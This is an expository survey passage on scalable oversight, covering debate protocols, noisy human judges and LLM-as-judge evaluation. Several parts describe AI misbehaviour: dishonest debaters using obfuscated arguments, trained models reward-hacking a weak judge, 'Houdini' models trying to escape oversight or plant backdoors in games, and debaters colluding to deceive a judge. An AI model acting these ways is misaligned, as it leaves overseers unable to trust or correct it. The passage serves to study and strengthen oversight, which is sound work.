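More evaluators and outside checks can help people judge a whole output better. Task decomposition is for tasks that are too large for anyone to check. AI systems break the task into small steps, and people check only some of them. The most studied version is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

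In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle this by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code, but the verdict on the whole program then depends on that check.

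### Human answers as steps in a computation

Theorists describe such a task as a computation, M, that can consult a human oracle, H. M can be a plan in ordinary language. "Oracle" is a computer science term for a source of answers whose workings the computation cannot inspect, and it does not imply that the answers are right. Hilton and Irving of UK AISI (2025), the British government's AI Security Institute, write it as

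H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. For the question of whether a study has a serious flaw, H might return yes with probability 0.75 and no with probability 0.25. M typically splits a question into smaller ones, like a branching tree, and people answer the questions at the tips. Carrying out the whole plan would take far too many human answers. Debate is meant to reach the same result with only a few of them.

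Small error rates add up when a task is split into many questions. Suppose the result is right only if all of 100 human answers are right, and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Now suppose five people answer each question and the majority decides. If the errors are random, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions, and the chance of any error among the 100 answers falls to about 0.1 percent. If the errors come from questions that mislead everyone, the chance stays at 63 percent. If half the errors are random and half come from misleading questions, the chance falls to 39 percent.

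The plan's failure rate also depends on how errors are distributed across the questions. Suppose each of the 100 answers is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the answers are always wrong together, the plan fails 1 percent of the time. If every run has exactly one wrong answer, the plan always fails.

### Judges whose answers vary

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate for judges who answer at random according to fixed probabilities. The honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing power to win, even against an opponent with no such limit. The debate has four steps:

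1. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan. Wherever it calls for human judgment, she states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. The two debaters draw a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to pick an answer with the probability Alice stated. Alice continues from that answer.
3. The other debater, Bob, can stop her at any one step and dispute her probability.
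4. The judge then puts the question from that step to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.

In the researchers' example, the plan is to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, so people read only that study.

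The method requires that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the result. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes must change by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. K is about 100 for the plan that needs all 100 answers, and about 1 for a plan that reports one of its 100 answers, picked at random. Without such a limit, Alice could change the outcome by misstating her figure at every step, each time by too little to detect.

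The protocol's main attraction is that the number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the plan, though it does grow with K². The number may still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, so this figure only illustrates how large the number could be.

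In this theory, disagreement between people does no harm, because Alice wins by predicting it. But the proof does not require the majority to be right. If three-quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, an honest Alice predicts 75 percent and leaves the study out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case of a judge who gives wrong answers to some set of questions.

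### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debate can also go wrong before it reaches a question that the judge could answer. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that at least one part is false but neither side can tell which. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can practically find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. Such arguments appeared without prompting in earlier experiments with debate.

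Prover-estimator debate avoids this by not requiring the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In every round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. Human judgment is used only in the last round, where it replaces Bob's estimate as the standard.

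Suppose Alice offers ten ranges, and one of them contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 10 percent chance of being the false one. If Alice says he is too pessimistic about some range, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice has, can always find estimates that she cannot reliably beat.

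The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving all its parts probabilities that are slightly too low. Alice can overcome this only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The argument that needs 100 right answers has ρ = 100, because if each answer is wrong 1 percent of the time and no two are ever wrong together, one answer is always wrong and the argument always fails. If the claim is instead that most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do, at least two of those six answers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. ρ is then only 3, so error rates of 1 percent overturn the conclusion at most 3 percent of the time.

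If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. Instability does not help a dishonest Alice win. The researchers expect many scientific and legal arguments to be stable because they rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and the researchers suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs. If debaters pick subclaims at random, with nine subclaims at each of five levels, they find a single hidden flaw about once in 9⁵, or 59,049, debates. With ρ = 3, this falls to about once in a number of debates on the order of 3⁵, or 243. However, the proof allows Bob computing power that includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 134 million for nine.

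A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because an error in the earlier definition had undermined the main theorem. The proof still assumes that the human answers in the last round are correct. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, lists testing the method with human participants as an open problem. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or decomposition can yet handle the kind of research they worry about, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

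### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of a debate and its input a judge must look at to reach the right verdict. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. For a million-bit input, it can be as low as about 20.

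The judge can read so little because Bob shows her where to look. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in the computation, and Bob gives the address of one step that he says is wrong. In a computation of a million steps, the address takes about 20 bits. The judge reads the address, Alice's one-bit result for that step and the two one-bit values that went into it, about 23 bits in all, and checks whether the result fits those values.

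Letting a judge choose at random what to read, and give the wrong verdict up to a third of the time, saves her only a few bits of reading. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, she must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits of the debate, or about 17 bits when the input is a million bits long.

These results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads or misjudges what she checks. The researchers leave open how the count changes if the debate must also consult human values or opinions. Making few checks clearly helps when the judge's errors are random. A judge who makes one check and errs 1 percent of the time is wrong in 1 percent of debates, rather than 63 percent. But a debater chooses which check she makes, so if she is consistently wrong about 1 percent of the steps in a million-step computation, a dishonest Bob has about 10,000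 steps he can point to.

### Letting one debater overrule some of the answers

Hilton and Irving's proposal is meant for this kind of error. In principle, the plan M could protect itself. It could ask enough people to average out noise and avoid the questions on which people are consistently wrong. They consider this a lot to ask of a plan, since its designer doesn't know which questions those are. Instead, they assume only that such questions are rare. If μ is a distribution over questions, people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from it. The debate then works as follows:

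1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds despite these replacements.

If the statement is false and people's errors make it look true, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers. He can also abuse the rule by replacing right answers with wrong ones. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

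Suppose μ gives equal weight to 100 questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can overrule one answer. An argument that depends on all 100 answers fails even if every one is right, but an argument that depends only on a majority survives if it has 60 answers in its favor. Arguments that depend on every detail also lose in prover-estimator debate.

The main difficulty is the choice of μ. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally meet from the questions trained debaters would put to them. Suppose people are wrong about 1 percent of ordinary questions, all of them in an obscure field where people are nearly always wrong. Debaters who benefit from confusion could steer most of their disputes into that field, so a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make the debate safe.

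Neither choice of μ removes the problem, and both still assume a limit on human error. If the rule counts ordinary questions, Bob's 1 percent allowance may cover almost everything the debate depends on, in which case Alice cannot establish even true statements. If it counts the debaters' questions, people's error rate on them may be far above 1 percent, and it may rise as the debaters improve. Developers can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

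Bob's marking rule is also too large to write down, because it must cover every possible question. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. During the debate, Cliff says whether to mark each question, and is reset before each one so that earlier questions cannot influence it. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff marks too many. But Cliff would have to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard. It is also unclear how well the proposal works with debaters of limited ability, because they can mark only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

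A reader of the proposal objected that nobody could measure ε by experiment, because many important questions have no reference answers. A reply in the same discussion offered two partial solutions. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time can give better answers than one person, and developers who know μ could use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little.

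The first solution works for mistakes that more effort would correct, but not for those that remain after long study. With the second, developers learn how much human error their system can practically guard against, which may be less than the amount people actually make. The reply included the admission that this option "isn't amazing". The same reader worried that Bob could mark every question that is relevant to the dispute, because they might be a tiny share of all questions.

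### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Most debate theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will decide, but in training they have to learn this from her verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied how much a few wrong verdicts can slow that learning.

In each round of Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters see a question, commit to an answer, exchange arguments and hear the judge's verdict. They know the set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answer. Let d be the most wrong answers that the best non-random strategy can be forced to give when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues proved that for every d there is a set of possible judges for which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where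 the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels cause only about k extra mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly than k, so the learner's error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. The debaters' error rate may stay many times higher than the share of wrong verdicts.

The construction repeats a single question in every round. With d = 10, there are 40 possible arguments, of which exactly one will convince the judge if the answer is yes and none will if the answer is no. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make 10 mistakes and then know the answer.

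If up to five verdicts may be wrong, one failure no longer rules out an argument. The debaters have to see each argument fail six times, which takes up to 120 rounds and causes up to 60 mistakes. Other strategies may do somewhat better, but none avoids growth in proportion to k × d. Allowing for wrong verdicts adds so many rounds and mistakes because each verdict gives little information. It concerns only two of the 40 arguments, whereas a label would give the answer directly.

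The result shows that such cases exist, but real debates may not resemble them. It concerns debaters who cooperate to find the answer, and it assumes an adversary who sees their move in each round before deciding whether to corrupt the verdict. Human error would rarely follow the pattern such an adversary would choose. Lechner and colleagues found a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set of judges with a finite d, so the damage has an upper limit of the same form.

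Errors at random moments can also be damaging. In another example, the judge's correct verdicts favor the right answer three times in four if the debaters choose their arguments at random. Debaters who follow the majority of past verdicts then make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the verdict is corrupted to favor the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, the verdicts favor the right answer only half of the time (⅔ × ¾) and contain no information. Over 300 rounds, 100 corrupted verdicts lead to about 150 mistakes. Damage on this scale requires a high error rate. If only a tenth of rounds were corrupted, the verdicts would favor the right answer 67.5 percent of the time, and following the majority would still work.

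### Rating overseers and systems on one scale

Theory cannot say how often a real judge will be right about a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play games against each other. A Guard tries to catch or correct a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. Each model receives one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Chess players use Elo ratings to predict results, and here they give

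P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A Houdini with a lead of 400 points wins ten times as often as the Guard.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until models are able enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once models play as well as possible. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The Chatbot Arena ratings are themselves human feedback, and Engels and colleagues suspect that some deviations from the pattern reflect what voters like rather than ability.

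They then fitted the ratings for four oversight games and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
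| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more able models were better judges but not more successful debaters. This held on three sets of questions, while on a fourth the judge and debater ratings were both mostly flat. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did. Even for debate, a success rate near one half would be a poor basis for trusting a powerful system, and the estimated rates fall further as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows.

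The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the game favors the overseer enough to make them evenly matched, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Dividing the gap into equal steps gives the following overall chances.

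| Steps | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but each extra step adds another chance to fail, as with the plan that needs 100 right answers. The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that a system that passes one check can be fully trusted in the next. The judges were language models, and the success rate for debate applies only if the two debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

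### Experiments with weak judges

Experiments with human judges have given mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. The larger experiments of 2026 used weaker language models as judges, which allows thousands of debates but does not test human errors directly.

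In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model propose an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the same model then argued for its answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem in both conditions, then decided whether the answer was right. No model had to defend a position it did not hold. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

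| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
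| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where it did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges checked much less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Recchia and colleagues found that people can make a similar mistake with one-sided advice. Where debate helped, most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues regard their own explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs of models.

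Debate may also be too hard for a weak judge, who has to settle a dispute between two experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the experts try to settle it themselves. Two models start with different answers to an expert-level question, one of them correct. In each round, both look for the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depends, and then each keeps its answer or switches to the other's. Standard debate doesn't allow switching. The discussion ends when the models agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds, and the judge then gives the final answer.

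Judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after standard debate, about what they would get by guessing between the two answers, and 62.1 percent after the cooperative discussion. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models agree on, her accuracy is roughly

P(models agree on the right answer) + P(models still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that she picks the right side of a remaining dispute. Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 40 percent of cases and on a wrong one in 20 percent. A judge who guesses in the remaining 40 percent will be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after a debate.

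This improves the outcome mostly by relying less on the judge. When the models agree on a wrong answer, she will usually accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models sincerely try to find the truth, and note that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest model. The set-up also leaves out questions on which both models start with the same wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues give a theoretical reason to take cooperation seriously. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds.

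Neither experiment trained the debaters to win, which is when a judge's weaknesses matter most. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces human evaluators. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In debate, the judge also read a critique by a second copy of the model being trained, and this copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The reward was the average of eight verdicts.

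In the baseline, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's consistent errors. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With debate, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 percent, compared with peaks of 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for training on the known answers. The small gain in peak accuracy matters less than the lack of a later decline, because developers without known answers would not know when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the first model answered the critique made up for this.

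The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will probably lead them to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them in some similar way. However, 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

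## Comparing human and algorithmic evaluators when the human labels are noisy

Most of the recent debate experiments used language models as judges, and developers often grade outputs with models instead of people. They usually justify this by showing that the model agrees with human labels. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the labels are often wrong, because the judge with the highest agreement may make the same mistakes as people.

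### The agreement ceiling

Suppose the human labels for a set of yes-or-no questions are right 80 percent of the time. A judge that is always right agrees with the labels only 80 percent of the time, while one that matches every label, including the mistakes, agrees 100 percent of the time. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time, with errors independent of the human ones, agrees with the labels 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time.

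When a judge and a label disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. An agreement figure therefore limits the judge's accuracy to a range, which is often wide.

| Agreement with labels that are 80% accurate | Lowest possible accuracy of the judge | Highest possible accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 48% | 88% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

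If 80 percent of the human labels are correct, a perfectly accurate judge would agree with them 80 percent of the time. Above that level, more agreement lowers the highest accuracy the judge could have. For example, a judge that agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time must have repeated at least half of the human mistakes.

Noisy labels also make real improvement look smaller than it is. If the errors are independent, agreement equals 0.2 + 0.6 × accuracy, so a judge that improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy gains only 6 points of agreement, from 68 to 74 percent.

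*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of classroom teaching, where even expert raters were very unreliable. By the usual measures, the study's encoder models, which are language models that classify or score text instead of writing it, achieved "super-human" results on every task. Methods that allowed for errors in the human labels showed that the models relied on spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases.

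### Separating bias from variance

AlpacaEval, a 2023 test of chatbots, published separate figures for the bias and variance of its evaluators. Its developers had four people compare each of about 650 pairs of answers, and had a GPT-4 evaluator judge each pair four times. They defined bias as how often an evaluator's most common verdict differed from the most common human verdict, and variance as how often a single verdict differed from the majority of the other three.

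| | Agreement with the human majority | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 66% | 0% by definition | 34% |
| GPT-4 evaluator | 69% | 28% | 15% |

GPT-4 matched the human majority slightly more often than a person did, because its judgments varied much less. But the variances in the two rows do not measure quite the same thing. The human variance compares four different people, so it includes their lasting differences in taste and severity, whereas GPT-4's variance compares the model with itself, and its lasting preferences count as bias instead.

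Some of GPT-4's measured bias also comes from noise in the human reference, since four people are a small panel. If each person independently picks the population's favorite answer with the same probability, the 34 percent figure implies that this probability is about 74 percent. The majority of four people, with ties broken at random, would then miss the favorite about 17 percent of the time, so even a judge that always picked the favorite would appear to have a bias of that size. People have a bias of zero only because the human majority is compared with itself. If most people wrongly prefer longer answers, that preference counts as correct in the table.

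*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variance of LLM judges by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task. The two models' median rates across tasks were lower, at 4 and 6 percent, but on 28 percent of tasks more than a fifth of the verdicts differed. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the models would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs. Setting the models to always give their most probable output reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

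A majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time. Running a small model 11 times is cheap, so a developer can remove most of this noise more easily than with people. But repetition only shows which verdict a model tends to give under one set of instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25 percent of the cases tested. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 76 percent of tasks, although both models came from the same company. GPT-4o-mini seemed to favor the answer it saw first, which won on 21 of 29 tasks. But the paper uses the letter A both for the first answer shown and for one fixed answer in each pair, so this result could partly reflect a real preference for the fixed answer.

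Evaluators can also differ in how they combine several criteria into one verdict. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied reviewers who score, for example, a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall score. Let x be the scores on the criteria, y the overall score, f(x) the average overall score that reviewers give for x, and g(x) a formula fitted to the data. The average squared error of the formula then has two parts:

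E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + E[Var(y | x)]

A better formula can reduce the first part of the error. The second part, irreducible error, is the variation in overall scores among reviewers who gave identical scores on every criterion, which no formula based on those scores alone can predict. Kitch and Shah assumed only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. On hotel ratings, this approach reduced their estimate of the first part by as much as 69 percent compared with a weighted sum, but the gain was small relative to the irreducible error.

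By one estimate, nearly 16 percent of decisions based on reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, would change if every reviewer combined the criteria the way reviewers collectively do. A model that always combines criteria the same way would avoid this inconsistency, though it might weight some of them wrongly. In a comparison of reviews by people and two older models, GPT-4o weighed the criteria more like people than Llama 3.1 70B did, and was also more consistent from one review to the next.

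A less noisy evaluator can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Suppose each expert's score is a shared consensus plus independent noise, and two experts' scores have a correlation of R. An evaluator that gave the consensus score would have a correlation of √R with each expert, which is higher than R. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), for example, pairs of business experts graded long answers to management problems, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.29. Under this model, the consensus score would have a correlation of about 0.54 with each expert's score.

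Arnal and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the experts with DeepSeek v4-Pro as a judge. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Two experts' rankings of six models' answers had a τ of 0.34 to 0.43, depending on how the experts graded. The judge's rankings had a τ of 0.47 to 0.51 with those of individual experts.

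They dismiss the judge's advantage as an artefact of its exaggerated scores. On a five-point scale, it gave the best model 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst model 2.72 where they gave 3.04. But exaggeration alone can't explain the result, since stretching every score by the same factor leaves the rankings unchanged. Lower noise is a plausible explanation. On average, the judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, so it could be adequate for choosing the best one. Its scores would be less reliable for deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard. On checklists of what a good answer should contain, it credited the worst model with 27 percent of the items, while the experts credited it with 38 percent.

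### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The developer needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. The test compares the model with each annotator, using the rest of the group as the standard:

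1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out person's label does.
2. Calculate M, the share of items on which the model matches the group at least as well as the person, and P, the share on which the person matches it at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether M is significantly greater than P minus an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. If it is, the model wins against that person.
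4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the first two annotators and the model label an answer "good", while the third annotator labels it "bad". When the third annotator is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and the third matches neither, so the item counts for the model. When the first annotator is left out, the remaining two disagree. The model and the first annotator each match one of them, so the item counts for both.

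A model can pass without being as good as a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With the 0.2 allowance, a model with M = 0.75 can win against an expert with P = 0.90 if there are enough items.

On eight of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, all from 2024, passed without being shown examples. The exceptions were expert comparisons of chatbot answers and expert ratings of summaries, though some models passed on the summaries after seeing four examples. Within the skin lesion dataset, all the models that could process images passed on color but struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry. These models are now well out of date, so their pass rates matter less than what the test rewards.

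Calderon and colleagues proved that the best-scoring judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority label or, for numerical scores, their average. This standard works well if people's errors are independent. If three annotators are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, a judge that is always right matches each of them on 80 percent, while any two annotators match on only 68 percent. But if all three are wrong about the same 20 percent of items, the left-out person always matches the other two, so P = 1, while the judge that is always right has M = 0.8. That judge fails even with the largest recommended allowance, while a model that copies the shared mistakes passes.

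The test is also hard to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because it is then difficult to show that anyone matches the group better than anyone else. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful because failure can alert developers to unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. But it also means a good model may fail where human labels are least reliable.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws panels of human labels, replaces one label in each panel with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. In simulations with known answers, it was correct more often than earlier methods about whether a model could replace people. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the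 task. Because the test still measures agreement with people, a model can pass by making the same errors they do.

### How many people a panel of models is worth

A developer can also replace a group of people with a group of models. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models from ten companies label 1,000 items in each of three tasks. Two tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third was to choose the more plausible explanation of an event. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and the researchers treated the split in those people's labels as the target.

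Their first measure is how closely the panel reproduces the human split. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the first label, 30 percent the second and 10 percent the third. A single label from a random person is a poor estimate of that split. Its expected squared error, added up over the three labels, is

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

The average of m independent human labels has an expected squared error of 0.54/m, so a panel of models with a squared error of 0.18 is as accurate as the average of three human labels. In the first task, the average squared error was 0.454 for one human label and 0.197 for the panel of 32 models, so the panel was equivalent to 0.454/0.197 = 2.3 labels.

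Their second measure is how varied the models' deviations from the human split are. Let q be the average squared similarity between two models' deviations over all items, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. The diversity of k models is

k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

This equals k if their deviations are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. In the first task q was 0.212, which gives 32/(1 + 31 × 0.212) = 4.2. Li and colleagues then calculated how many independent human labels would be equally diverse and got nearly the same number.

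| Task | Human labels with the same error | Human labels with the same diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, mixed sources (MNLI) | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Sentence pairs, picture captions (SNLI) | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| More plausible explanation (αNLI) | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The two measures differ because diversity ignores the size of the deviations and whether they cancel out. Suppose four models judge questions on which people are evenly split between two answers. In the first panel, the models form two unrelated pairs, and the members of each pair always give the same answer. In the second panel, any two models' deviations have a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation is lower in the first panel (0.33 versus 0.5), so the average of its answers is closer to the human split. Diversity falls as the squared correlations rise, and these average 0.33 in the first panel and 0.25 in the second. The second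 panel is therefore more diverse but less accurate at recovering the split. Li and colleagues constructed a case with the same results, in which diversity rises from 2 to 2.3 while the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

Neither number measures how often the panel is right. If all 32 models always gave the most common human label, their squared error in the example with a 60–30–10 split would be 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The panel would be worth only about two human labels (0.54/0.26), even though it would predict the human majority perfectly. A panel can get a low score because it doesn't reproduce human disagreement, and that failure may be harmless if the developer needs a single verdict. A panel that copied the human split exactly would also copy the mistakes in it. Li and colleagues warn that their figures are not general rates for replacing people with models.

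The study is better evidence that adding similar models soon stops helping, as the limit for correlated errors predicts. If further models were like the first 32, an unlimited number would raise the values in the first column only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Changing which models were on the panel helped more. The researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate ones. The best replacements raised diversity by 25 to 56 percent and the majority vote's agreement with the reference labels by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

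### Research proposals, facts and classrooms

People can still evaluate better than models when a judgment requires expertise and can't be checked quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

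Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent after discussion when they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent. They estimated this by comparing each preference with scores drawn at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83 percent when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 of the pairs.

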